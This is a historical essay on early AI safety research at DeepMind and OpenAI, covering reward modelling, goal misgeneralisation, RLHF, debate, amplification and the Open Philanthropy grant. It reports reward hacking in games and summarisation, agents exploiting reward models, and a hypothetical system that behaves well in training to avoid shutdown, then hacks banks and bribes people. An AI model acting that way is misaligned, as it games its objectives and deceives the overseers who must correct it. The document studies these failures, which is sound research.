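The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from examples, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The researchers support the second assumption with a well-known type of problem in computer science. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once can take an enormous amount of time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. They also cite peer review, in which scientists assess papers they might not have been able to write. This example is weaker than it looks, because reviewers regularly miss errors and fraud, and a capable agent that learned to please its reviewers would have an incentive to produce the kinds of errors they miss.

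Leike and his co-authors wrote that readers should not take the proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out, and they listed ways it might fail. Small mistakes by one agent might lead to larger mistakes in the next. If the user forgets to check some aspect of the work, the new agent may do anything with that aspect. They described the agent's ability to exploit flaws in the reward model as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

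They already had evidence of this from Atari games. In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and let a new agent learn from it. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the real game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly, and no human was still giving feedback to correct it. People who keep giving feedback during training can catch such behaviour if they recognise it. In another comparison, across nine games, the learned reward tracked the true score well in some, such as *Beamrider*, and badly in others, such as *Breakout*.

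The proposal concerns one agent and one user, and it also leaves out the political question of whose preferences an AI system should follow when people disagree. The researchers called this question obviously important but outside their scope. In practice, whoever controlled the system would decide much of it, and the founders were arguing with Google over that control in Project Mario.

Even if a method worked, outsiders would not know whether to trust it. The paper therefore suggests *safety certificates*, evidence that a developer could show to a third party, such as a score on a secret set of tests or a proof that a computer can check. Leike later continued his work on human feedback at OpenAI.

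### Goal misgeneralisation and the team in 2022

By 2022 DeepMind had two groups working on these questions, an Alignment team and a Scalable Alignment team. One of the year's main results came from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. Krakovna was the only one of the three 2016 recruits among the paper's seven authors.

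Their main example takes place in a simulated 3D landscape with several coloured spheres. The agent earns reward for visiting the spheres in the correct order, which changes between rounds, and loses reward for a wrong visit. During training, it is often accompanied by a simple program that visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent learns to follow this partner and usually gets the order right on the first attempt.

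The researchers then swapped the partner for one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, moving skilfully around the obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have noticed the mistake, because it observed its rewards. But in training, visiting the spheres in the right order and following the partner had led to the same behaviour, and nothing had taught the agent which of the two its designers meant.

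Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from ordinary failure. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did little. An agent that fails this way scores around zero. Goal misgeneralisation is worse because the agent keeps its skills and uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concludes from the same distinction that some improvements in a system's competence in new situations could make the problem worse, since the system would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

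The paper describes the problem using a scheme from Ortega's earlier work, in which designers turn their wishes into a blueprint, such as a reward function, and the finished system shows some behaviour. In the 2017 boat race, the blueprint did not match the wishes, while with the coloured spheres, the blueprint was fine but the behaviour did not match it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still treats these two gaps as the main ways training by reward could produce a dangerous agent.

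Language models can have the same fault. The researchers showed Gopher, DeepMind's large language model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the model asks the user for each value before answering. When they gave it the sum 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to always ask a question before answering.

More varied training helps, because an agent that has met unreliable partners has a reason to stop trusting them blindly. But it is hard to think of every relevant variation in advance, and much harder outside a simulation. Shah and his co-authors also pointed out that they had designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The spheres are better evidence, because the researchers found that case in a colleague's existing project.

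They were cautious about the largest risk too. An AI system with a goal its designers didn't intend could behave perfectly in training because it knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. Training alone couldn't tell the designers whether they had this system or one that does what they intend. The paper tells a story in which such a system hacks into banks and bribes people to approve its work. The researchers called the story "quite implausible" as written, but they knew of no technical reason why something like it could not happen. Other members of the team differed over how much to fear. In the same year, several of them published responses to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and they disagreed with him and with one another on a number of points.

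The work has since grown into a larger AGI safety programme at Google DeepMind. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the programme also covers deliberate misuse and has an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, that recommends safety measures.

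## OpenAI's first safety researchers, 2016 to 2020

OpenAI's safety work grew out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published in June 2016. Only one of its six authors, John Schulman, was at OpenAI. The others were at Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of the others, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then moved to OpenAI and became its safety team. Over the next four years they worked mainly on how to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write down. Their method later became a standard part of training chatbots.

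### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues explained their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If its reward depends only on mess, the robot may knock over a vase to clean faster, which is a *negative side effect*. It might also engage in *reward hacking* by shutting its eyes, throwing a cover over the mess, or hiding from people so that they cannot tell it about new messes. Both problems come from a badly written reward function.

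*Scalable oversight* concerns goals that are impractical to check often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a phone that someone has dropped. It could ask the staff whether they have lost anything, but they will not answer a question about every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from a few answers.

A robot can also cause harm when its goal is right. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try new things, and *safe exploration* means it can experiment with mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. For example, behavior that a robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

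"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) considered several ways to stop a robot from breaking a vase while moving a box, and found problems with each. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains far too many breakable things to list. A general penalty for changes to the room would give the robot a reason to resist changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the room with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could also penalise the robot for having influence, using a standard measure of how precisely its actions control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for almost nothing, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. The paper offered these ideas as starting points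 for experiments.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately used everyday examples. Amodei later said that machine learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their makers, or worried that talking about it would feed that fear. He was also unhappy with the AI risk community because its abstract discussions of AGI gave researchers nothing to act on. The paper therefore says little about superintelligence and warns that extreme scenarios could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote on Google's research blog that the five problems were minor at the time but would matter for future systems.

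It also helped that Amodei and his coauthors built such systems themselves. Amodei had helped lead a well-known speech recognition project, and he had noticed a problem that even an engineer with no interest in AGI would want to fix: a program trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could recognize American speakers perfectly but do terribly with a British or Indian accent.

Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, which later gave OpenAI a grant, recommended the paper as a guide to the research he would be most excited to fund. Four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation, so his praise is weak evidence of opinion in the wider field. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a post published with the paper, OpenAI acknowledged that many machine learning researchers still wondered how much safety research could be done yet. The paper made safety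 research easier to take seriously, but a year later Amodei was still trying to convince some of his colleagues.

### A team of two

Amodei joined OpenAI in about July 2016. Its researchers attracted him, and he thought it a good place to think about safety alongside research already under way. Christiano was already close to the lab. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed him at Berkeley, but he wrote OpenAI's post about the paper with Greg Brockman, the lab's chief technology officer.

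*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) is an interview with Amodei from a year after he joined OpenAI. OpenAI then had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks. They mainly did technical research, but also spent a little time on how to get AI organisations to cooperate with one another and with policymakers. Amodei said three or four people were doing technical safety work, which suggests that one or two helped from outside the team.

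Amodei told Wiblin that most of OpenAI's staff thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it so early. When he showed them results, some were persuaded. Others replied that the work was ordinary machine learning and that they did not see what it had to do with AGI. Amodei admitted that they might be right. If so, the team would have done some useful machine learning and could work on safety later, whereas if the work did matter, an early start would be very valuable.

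He was fairly optimistic. He thought it perhaps more likely than not that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer, and he disagreed with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who considered catastrophe the default outcome. But he thought a badly handled AGI could in principle destroy humanity, and he compared his work to installing a fire alarm. He said he was not trying to slow AI down and that his research might even speed it up slightly.

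Amodei distrusted long chains of reasoning that nobody could test, but he could only hope that lessons from weak systems would also apply to strong ones.

### The boat race

Within months of Amodei's arrival, OpenAI came across a real case of reward hacking. OpenAI had built Universe, software that let agents learn from many computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

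OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, described an agent that scored highly in a boat-racing game without finishing the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

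DeepMind (2020) later used the CoastRunners boat race to explain a more general mistake. Designers often add small rewards along the way, because a system rewarded only at the finish may never get there by chance. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which behaviour earns the most. Designers can avoid this by giving every position on the course a value and rewarding the boat only for moving to a position of higher value, with an equal loss for moving back. A boat that circles then loses on each lap whatever it gained. In CoastRunners, however, the points came from the game itself, and the researchers could not change them.

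Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate human players, letting people judge its behaviour, or training it on many racing games so that it might learn that the goal is to finish the race. They pointed out that the last approach could also fail, because an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as minor in a game where it was serious.

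*Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017) presented the race in January 2017 as part of a plan to study several of the five problems in such games. By July, OpenAI was giving Universe less attention because the way it connected to games had made training difficult. Reward hacking continued after Universe ended, and it featured in OpenAI's August 2026 report on how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

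### Learning from human preferences

Six months after the boat race post, the team published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The experiment used human judgement to train agents without showing them any score. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three, including Jan Leike and Shane Legg, at DeepMind. The method is now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

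An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for anyone to watch in full. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to judge its behaviour in the person's place. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised, trying to earn as much predicted reward as possible. A person occasionally chose the better of two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The reward model learned from all the choices so far.

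People found it easier to compare clips than to give consistent scores, but an agent needs a number to maximise. The researchers got one by assuming that each moment of behaviour has a hidden reward, and that people usually choose the clip with the higher total. If R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's totals for clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

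Suppose the agent is playing Pong, and the reward model gives a total of 2 to clip A and 1 to clip B. Since exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The penalty for a prediction is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(the choice the person made)

If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chooses B, perhaps because the agent wins a point in it, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. It might lower A's total to 1.4 and raise B's to 1.6, which would give B a 55% chance of being chosen and reduce the loss to about 0.60. After many such corrections, the model gives high rewards to the kinds of behaviour that people choose.

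The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, as it does with two chess players' ratings, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The researchers also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% in the example to about 71%. In most of the experiments, they trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This was a rough way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

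The method needed surprisingly little human feedback. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a robot walk, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, for which the researchers used 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game *Enduro*, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained by a similar method on the real score. In *Qbert*, the agent failed to pass the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Contractors usually took three to five seconds over each comparison, and the tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

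These tests only showed that the method could recover a score that already existed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score. That took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. They trained another robot to run on one leg, and a car in *Enduro* to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

Each result with real human feedback comes from only one training run, and the researchers themselves judged the backflips and the other new behaviours, so someone outside the team might have needed longer to teach them. But the method clearly worked, and it solved a problem that had made human feedback impractical for large systems.

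The method also failed when the agent got all its feedback at the start. In tests where a program that knew the true score compared the clips in place of a person, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up very long rallies that repeated the same moves. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Amodei called the method "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem, and he told Wiblin that another problem was AI systems that trick the people judging them.

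### Debate and amplification

A person can easily tell a good backflip from a bad one, but can't easily tell whether a long mathematical proof is correct or which economic policy will work best over ten years. In 2018, OpenAI's team published two proposals for these harder cases. Both used AI systems to help people make the judgement, as did Leike's recursive reward modelling at DeepMind later that year.

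In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two agents to argue in front of a person. Each agent answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements. The person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent learns to win the debate.

Suppose someone asks two AI agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The person may not have thought of the passport or known about the express service, but can judge each point once Alice or Bob raises it.

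Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, an agent that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so both will learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues supported it with an argument from computer science. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the judge can do sums and check whether one number is prime but has no time to check a million. Bob says the total is wrong. Alice must then say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. If her total was false, at least one of these figures is false too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about twenty rounds a single number is left for the judge to check, so Alice can win only if her total was true.

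The general result assumes a judge who can do only quick calculations. By checking a single proposed answer, this judge can solve problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can solve problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. "AI Safety via Debate" stressed that the comparison was only an analogy, because real systems do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

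They also ran an experiment with handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, and one named the true digit while the other named a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not fake, to a judge, a small image-recognition program that saw only those pixels. The judge then chose between the two digits. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The test was demanding for the honest agent because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

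The rule that agents must name their digit at the start made a large difference. When the liar could change its story during the game, the judge's accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. Some lies worked much better than others. The judge often accepted that a 5 was an 8, probably because the agents could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest agent could not point to the dark area where an 8 would have had a line.

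The experiment is evidence more about the rules of the game than about training, because the agents did not learn to debate. They found their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge. They also had more information than the judge, whereas the long-term worry is about systems that understand more than the judge does. The researchers played a similar game informally with people, who argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. The researchers found that lying was extremely difficult in this game, but left formal tests for later.

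Irving and colleagues discussed several ways debate could fail. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, so an agent might win by telling them what they want to hear. Better instructions, trained judges or a majority vote might help, but nobody knew whether people were good enough judges to start with. In a debate about advanced mathematics, the judge might not understand the words in the disputed step. The PSPACE result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and a real system might not be able to find an honest argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this last problem with formal debates in which the honest side has the advantage even when its computing time is limited.

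Amplification uses copies of an AI system as helpers rather than opponents. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who cannot answer a hard question alone but can break it into easier ones. The person gives these to several copies of the system and combines their answers, and the system learns to produce the combined answer directly. At first the system cannot answer any questions, so the person answers simple ones and the system learns to imitate those answers. After that, the person and the copies together can answer slightly harder questions than the system can alone, and the system learns from those answers too.

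The researchers tested this on five artificial tasks. In one, a list maps each of 64 numbers to another number, and the system has to find where a given number ends up after up to 64 jumps. A question about 64 jumps splits into two about 32 jumps, and so on down to one jump, which anyone can look up in the list. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training.

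The researchers used a program, not people, to split the questions, and they acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can do the same for real problems. Splitting a question about jumps is easy because the parts do not affect each other. It is much less clear how to divide a question about economic policy among helpers who each see only a small piece of it. The experiments showed that the training process could be stable without an outside source of correct answers, but they did not test the more doubtful half of the proposal.

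### From game clips to text

Both proposals needed systems that could discuss a question in words, and the systems available in 2018 were far too weak for this. Language also lets people express complicated values that are hard to show in a game. The team therefore applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, the language model OpenAI was then releasing in stages. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version with 774 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

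The labellers, who worked through the company Scale AI, saw four possible continuations of a text and chose the best. A reward model learned from their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to produce text that scored well. But a language model can get a high score by moving towards strange text that the reward model misjudges. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

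R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the new model gives to that text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a sentence, the penalty is about 4.6β, and training favors the sentence only if its score makes up for that. The penalty also keeps the text readable, since the original model wrote fairly natural English.

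Training GPT-2 on human comparisons worked well for style. With only 5,000 comparisons, it learned to continue stories in a more positive tone, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings, so the researchers called them "smart copiers". Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article.

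Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Some labellers may also have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The models had learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Even the researchers disagreed with each other about quality, choosing the same option out of four only about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of the questions about tone and 46% of those about summaries. Random guessing would give 25%. These disagreements made it hard to tell whether a labeller was careless or had different taste.

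Ziegler and colleagues reported that a change to their code had introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the model to write what people liked least. This would usually have produced nonsense, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty used in training, and the model kept writing natural English. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished, and nobody who saw the output in the meantime had a way to stop the run.

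The team tried summaries again the next year, using Reddit posts and supervising the labellers more closely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes three repeatable steps. People compare pairs of summaries, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model trains against the reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to those the posters had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. This was the strongest evidence so far that feedback could matter more than size. However, when the researchers trained a model too hard against the reward model, its predicted score kept rising while people liked the summaries less, another case of reward hacking.

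Those three steps became the basis of InstructGPT and then of ChatGPT. Later researchers simplified them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes RLHF as complex and often unstable, and presents a way to train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar for agents. It compares two whole sequences of behaviour using almost the same formula as in 2017, but replaces the exponential of each sequence's reward with the agent's own probability of that sequence.

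The work also made language models more useful, which makes it harder to judge as safety research. Amodei had said in 2017 that a method for specifying goals would both solve new machine learning tasks and make systems safer. By 2020 the method had clearly solved new tasks. It had also reduced ordinary faults, such as unhelpful summaries, but nobody had yet shown that it would control a system able to deceive its judges.

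### The departures of 2020

By then Amodei, one of the two people who started the safety team, had also become one of the people most responsible for making OpenAI's systems more powerful. He was vice president of research, had helped build GPT-2 and its much larger successor GPT-3, and set the lab's research direction with Ilya Sutskever.

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project. They had told the company it would probably focus less on product development and more on research. At a meeting, Amodei thanked Sam Altman and the staff and said they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Altman wished the group well and said OpenAI's focus on research, especially on safety, had never been stronger.

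Altman responded to the loss by including safety in Mira Murati's new job as senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and he called it a key part of the role. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, a service that let customers use its language models. Murati argued that the company would gain experience with safe deployment by carefully putting models into products.

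Both sides said they wanted safe AGI, and they visibly disagreed only about products. Murati's argument has some merit, because customers find faults that researchers miss. But a company that depends on sales has a reason to release a model before its researchers understand it, and people who wanted to do more research could reasonably prefer to work elsewhere. The public statements are weak evidence of how serious the disagreement was, because they all appeared in OpenAI's own announcement, where everyone had reason to be polite.

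The new project became Anthropic. Olah and Clark were among the founders, and Amodei became chief executive. In 2021 the company raised $124 million, with the stated aim of building more reliable general AI systems. This made it a competitor of OpenAI, where some of its staff had worked on safety.

In the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* on LessWrong, a forum that many people in the AI risk community read, one commenter wondered what alignment research was left at OpenAI. Another replied that Leike had recently joined the company and would lead its alignment team.

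## The AI risk community and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Amodei and Christiano, who made up OpenAI's first safety team, also advised Open Philanthropy. This San Francisco organisation helps Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give away their fortune. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. By then the AI risk community had spent several years trying to influence the labs by persuading researchers, paying for research and supplying staff. Some people in the community thought the grant was a cheap way to influence a leading lab, while others thought it was a serious mistake.

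### A book, two conferences and an open letter

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. He argued that such a machine could gain enormous power, and that its makers might fail to give it a safe goal. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August. DeepMind's founders had asked Google for an ethics board months before the book came out, so they did not need it to convince them. Bostrom more clearly influenced what safety researchers studied. DeepMind's work on off switches and its absent supervisor game both took up his arguments.

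From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for AI researchers from universities and companies and experts in economics, law and ethics. Musk and DeepMind's three founders attended. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's statements without permission, so that people would speak candidly. They also kept the meeting private until it was over, which probably made it easier for researchers to come when many of their colleagues thought fears about AI were silly. Bostrom spoke about how to make superintelligence safe, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, presented work on automation and jobs.

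Soon afterwards the institute published an open letter with a list of research priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute credits the first draft to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Daniel Dewey, one of its own researchers. More than five thousand people signed the letter. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss the subject as a hobby of people outside the field, though they did not commit any company to hire a safety researcher or spend money.

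The institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes five days of events, beginning with a two-day workshop for researchers the institute had funded. The speakers and panellists included Tallinn and the other two co-founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Martin Rees and Huw Price (CSER, 2017). Afterwards the institute published 23 principles for AI, one of which is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. By then Krakovna, Leike and Ortega were already at DeepMind, and Amodei had been at OpenAI for about six months. The meeting may have helped them find allies, but it came too late to explain why the labs had hired them.

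Karnofsky had himself changed his mind about AI risk. In 2014 he told people from MIRI that he could see how to do good in Africa but did not know how to improve the far future. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he attributed more than half of his change of mind to thinking about the subject for longer, and close to half to progress in AI. That progress would have continued without the book or the conferences, and would probably still have worried some people at the labs.

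### Donors, investors and recruits

After the Puerto Rico conference, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. The programme mainly supported researchers outside the big labs, so it did not create a safety team at any of them. One grant supported Christiano while he worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at Berkeley, and within a year he was working on safety at OpenAI. This is the clearest case of an outside grant supporting a researcher who then joined a lab's safety team.

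Investors had a more direct connection to the labs but little power over them. Tallinn and Musk held only small stakes in DeepMind, and they lost whatever influence these gave them when Google bought the company.

Musk had more influence at OpenAI, as a co-chair and a major donor. OpenAI says he gave $38 million before he left the board in 2018 (Axios, *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*, 2026). That is more than Open Philanthropy promised a year after Musk and his co-founders launched the lab.

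The community's most lasting contribution was probably the people it supplied to the labs. Leike and Krakovna both had ties to the community's institutes when DeepMind hired them, and Stuart Armstrong worked with the lab while staying at Oxford. Brundage, who led the 2018 survey of malicious uses of AI, later moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to OpenAI. A lab that wanted to study the long-term dangers of AI in 2016 had few other places to recruit from. Other researchers at the labs, including Ortega, Schulman and Amodei, came from ordinary machine learning.

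### The terms of the grant

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy to ask about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal, under which it would give $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could also spend it on making AI more powerful. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from working closely with the lab, and said the case for the grant depended on those benefits.

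Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The organisation also had to employ top researchers and be advancing the state of the art. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit best. Open Philanthropy thought that safety researchers would find it easier to do good work inside such a lab, and that having them there would make safety research more respectable elsewhere. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

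When OpenAI launched, it emphasised spreading AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, but it expected that some might appear.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for three things:

- alignment research, as far as there was promising work to do
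- intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause in future
- high-quality basic research

Basic research is an odd item on this list, because it can make AI more powerful as easily as safer. The published terms also gave Karnofsky no veto over what OpenAI built or released, so he would have to persuade the other directors.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who also came to work at OpenAI. These ties raise a question about favouritism. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to decide which labs were the most important, and two of those advisers worked at one of the labs it chose. They turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance, but a funder making its largest grant in the field should have wanted that judgement from people with less to gain. Karnofsky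 could already hear about OpenAI's safety work at home, so the board seat mainly added formal authority.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year, and more deeply after three years if it was considering renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI or in Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organizations' leaders agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy was helping it become one. OpenAI could stay a leading lab just by building more powerful systems, which might increase the danger. The other questions were better tests of the grant, but only people with inside knowledge could answer them.

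### What the seat cost

The $30 million grant was only about 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI, and some people thought Karnofsky had got his board seat cheaply. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if OpenAI had given up a seat for so little money, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was an endorsement from a funder trusted by people worried about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he thought this made the other recipients look less important.

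Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's approval. This reader suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the board seat only because this made it easier to turn other organisations away. Hoffman thought much of this was probably true but compatible with his explanation, since Open Philanthropy was still lending its name. Another reader had met nobody who took the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman was more worried that people who arrived a year later would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI as part of its AI safety work, hear no public criticism from the funder, and assume that the experts agreed.

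His argument is strongest on this point, because newcomers do rely on what established funders support. But it shows only that the endorsement was valuable to OpenAI, not that it was harmful. One commenter accepted most of his analysis but could not decide whether the effect was bad. If respectable organisations became associated with AI safety, more capable researchers might be willing to work on it.

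The claim that the price was low is weaker. Another reader observed that a pledge is not the same as money received. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was about $32 million. The grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. But Hoffman wrote that if the money was significant, then Open Philanthropy was substantially expanding an organisation "with a mission of increasing AI risk". Someone who thought OpenAI made the world safer could agree that the grant substantially expanded it without agreeing that this increased the risk.

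### Did the grant speed up AI?

After ChatGPT's release, more people accused Open Philanthropy of helping to start a race between AI companies. Some argued that speeding up AI development even very slightly could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of somewhat greater interest in alignment at one lab. Nobody has the numbers to settle this, so people's answers depend on whether they put more weight on a few extra months of preparation or on the character of the leading lab.

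Defenders of the grant replied that OpenAI already had wealthy donors and would have found the money elsewhere. They thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised money from investors sooner, and so created its for-profit company before 2019.

Some critics were not satisfied, because success in AI research depends partly on luck, and more money lets a lab try more often. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a major experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of leading to a breakthrough. A lab with no other funds could use the grant for 30 experiments, and its chance of at least one breakthrough would be

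1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

For a lab that already had $100 million, the grant would raise the chance from 63% to 73%. That is a smaller gain than for a poorer lab, and it shrinks further as other donors give more. The critics were right that extra money has some effect even when a lab has other funders.

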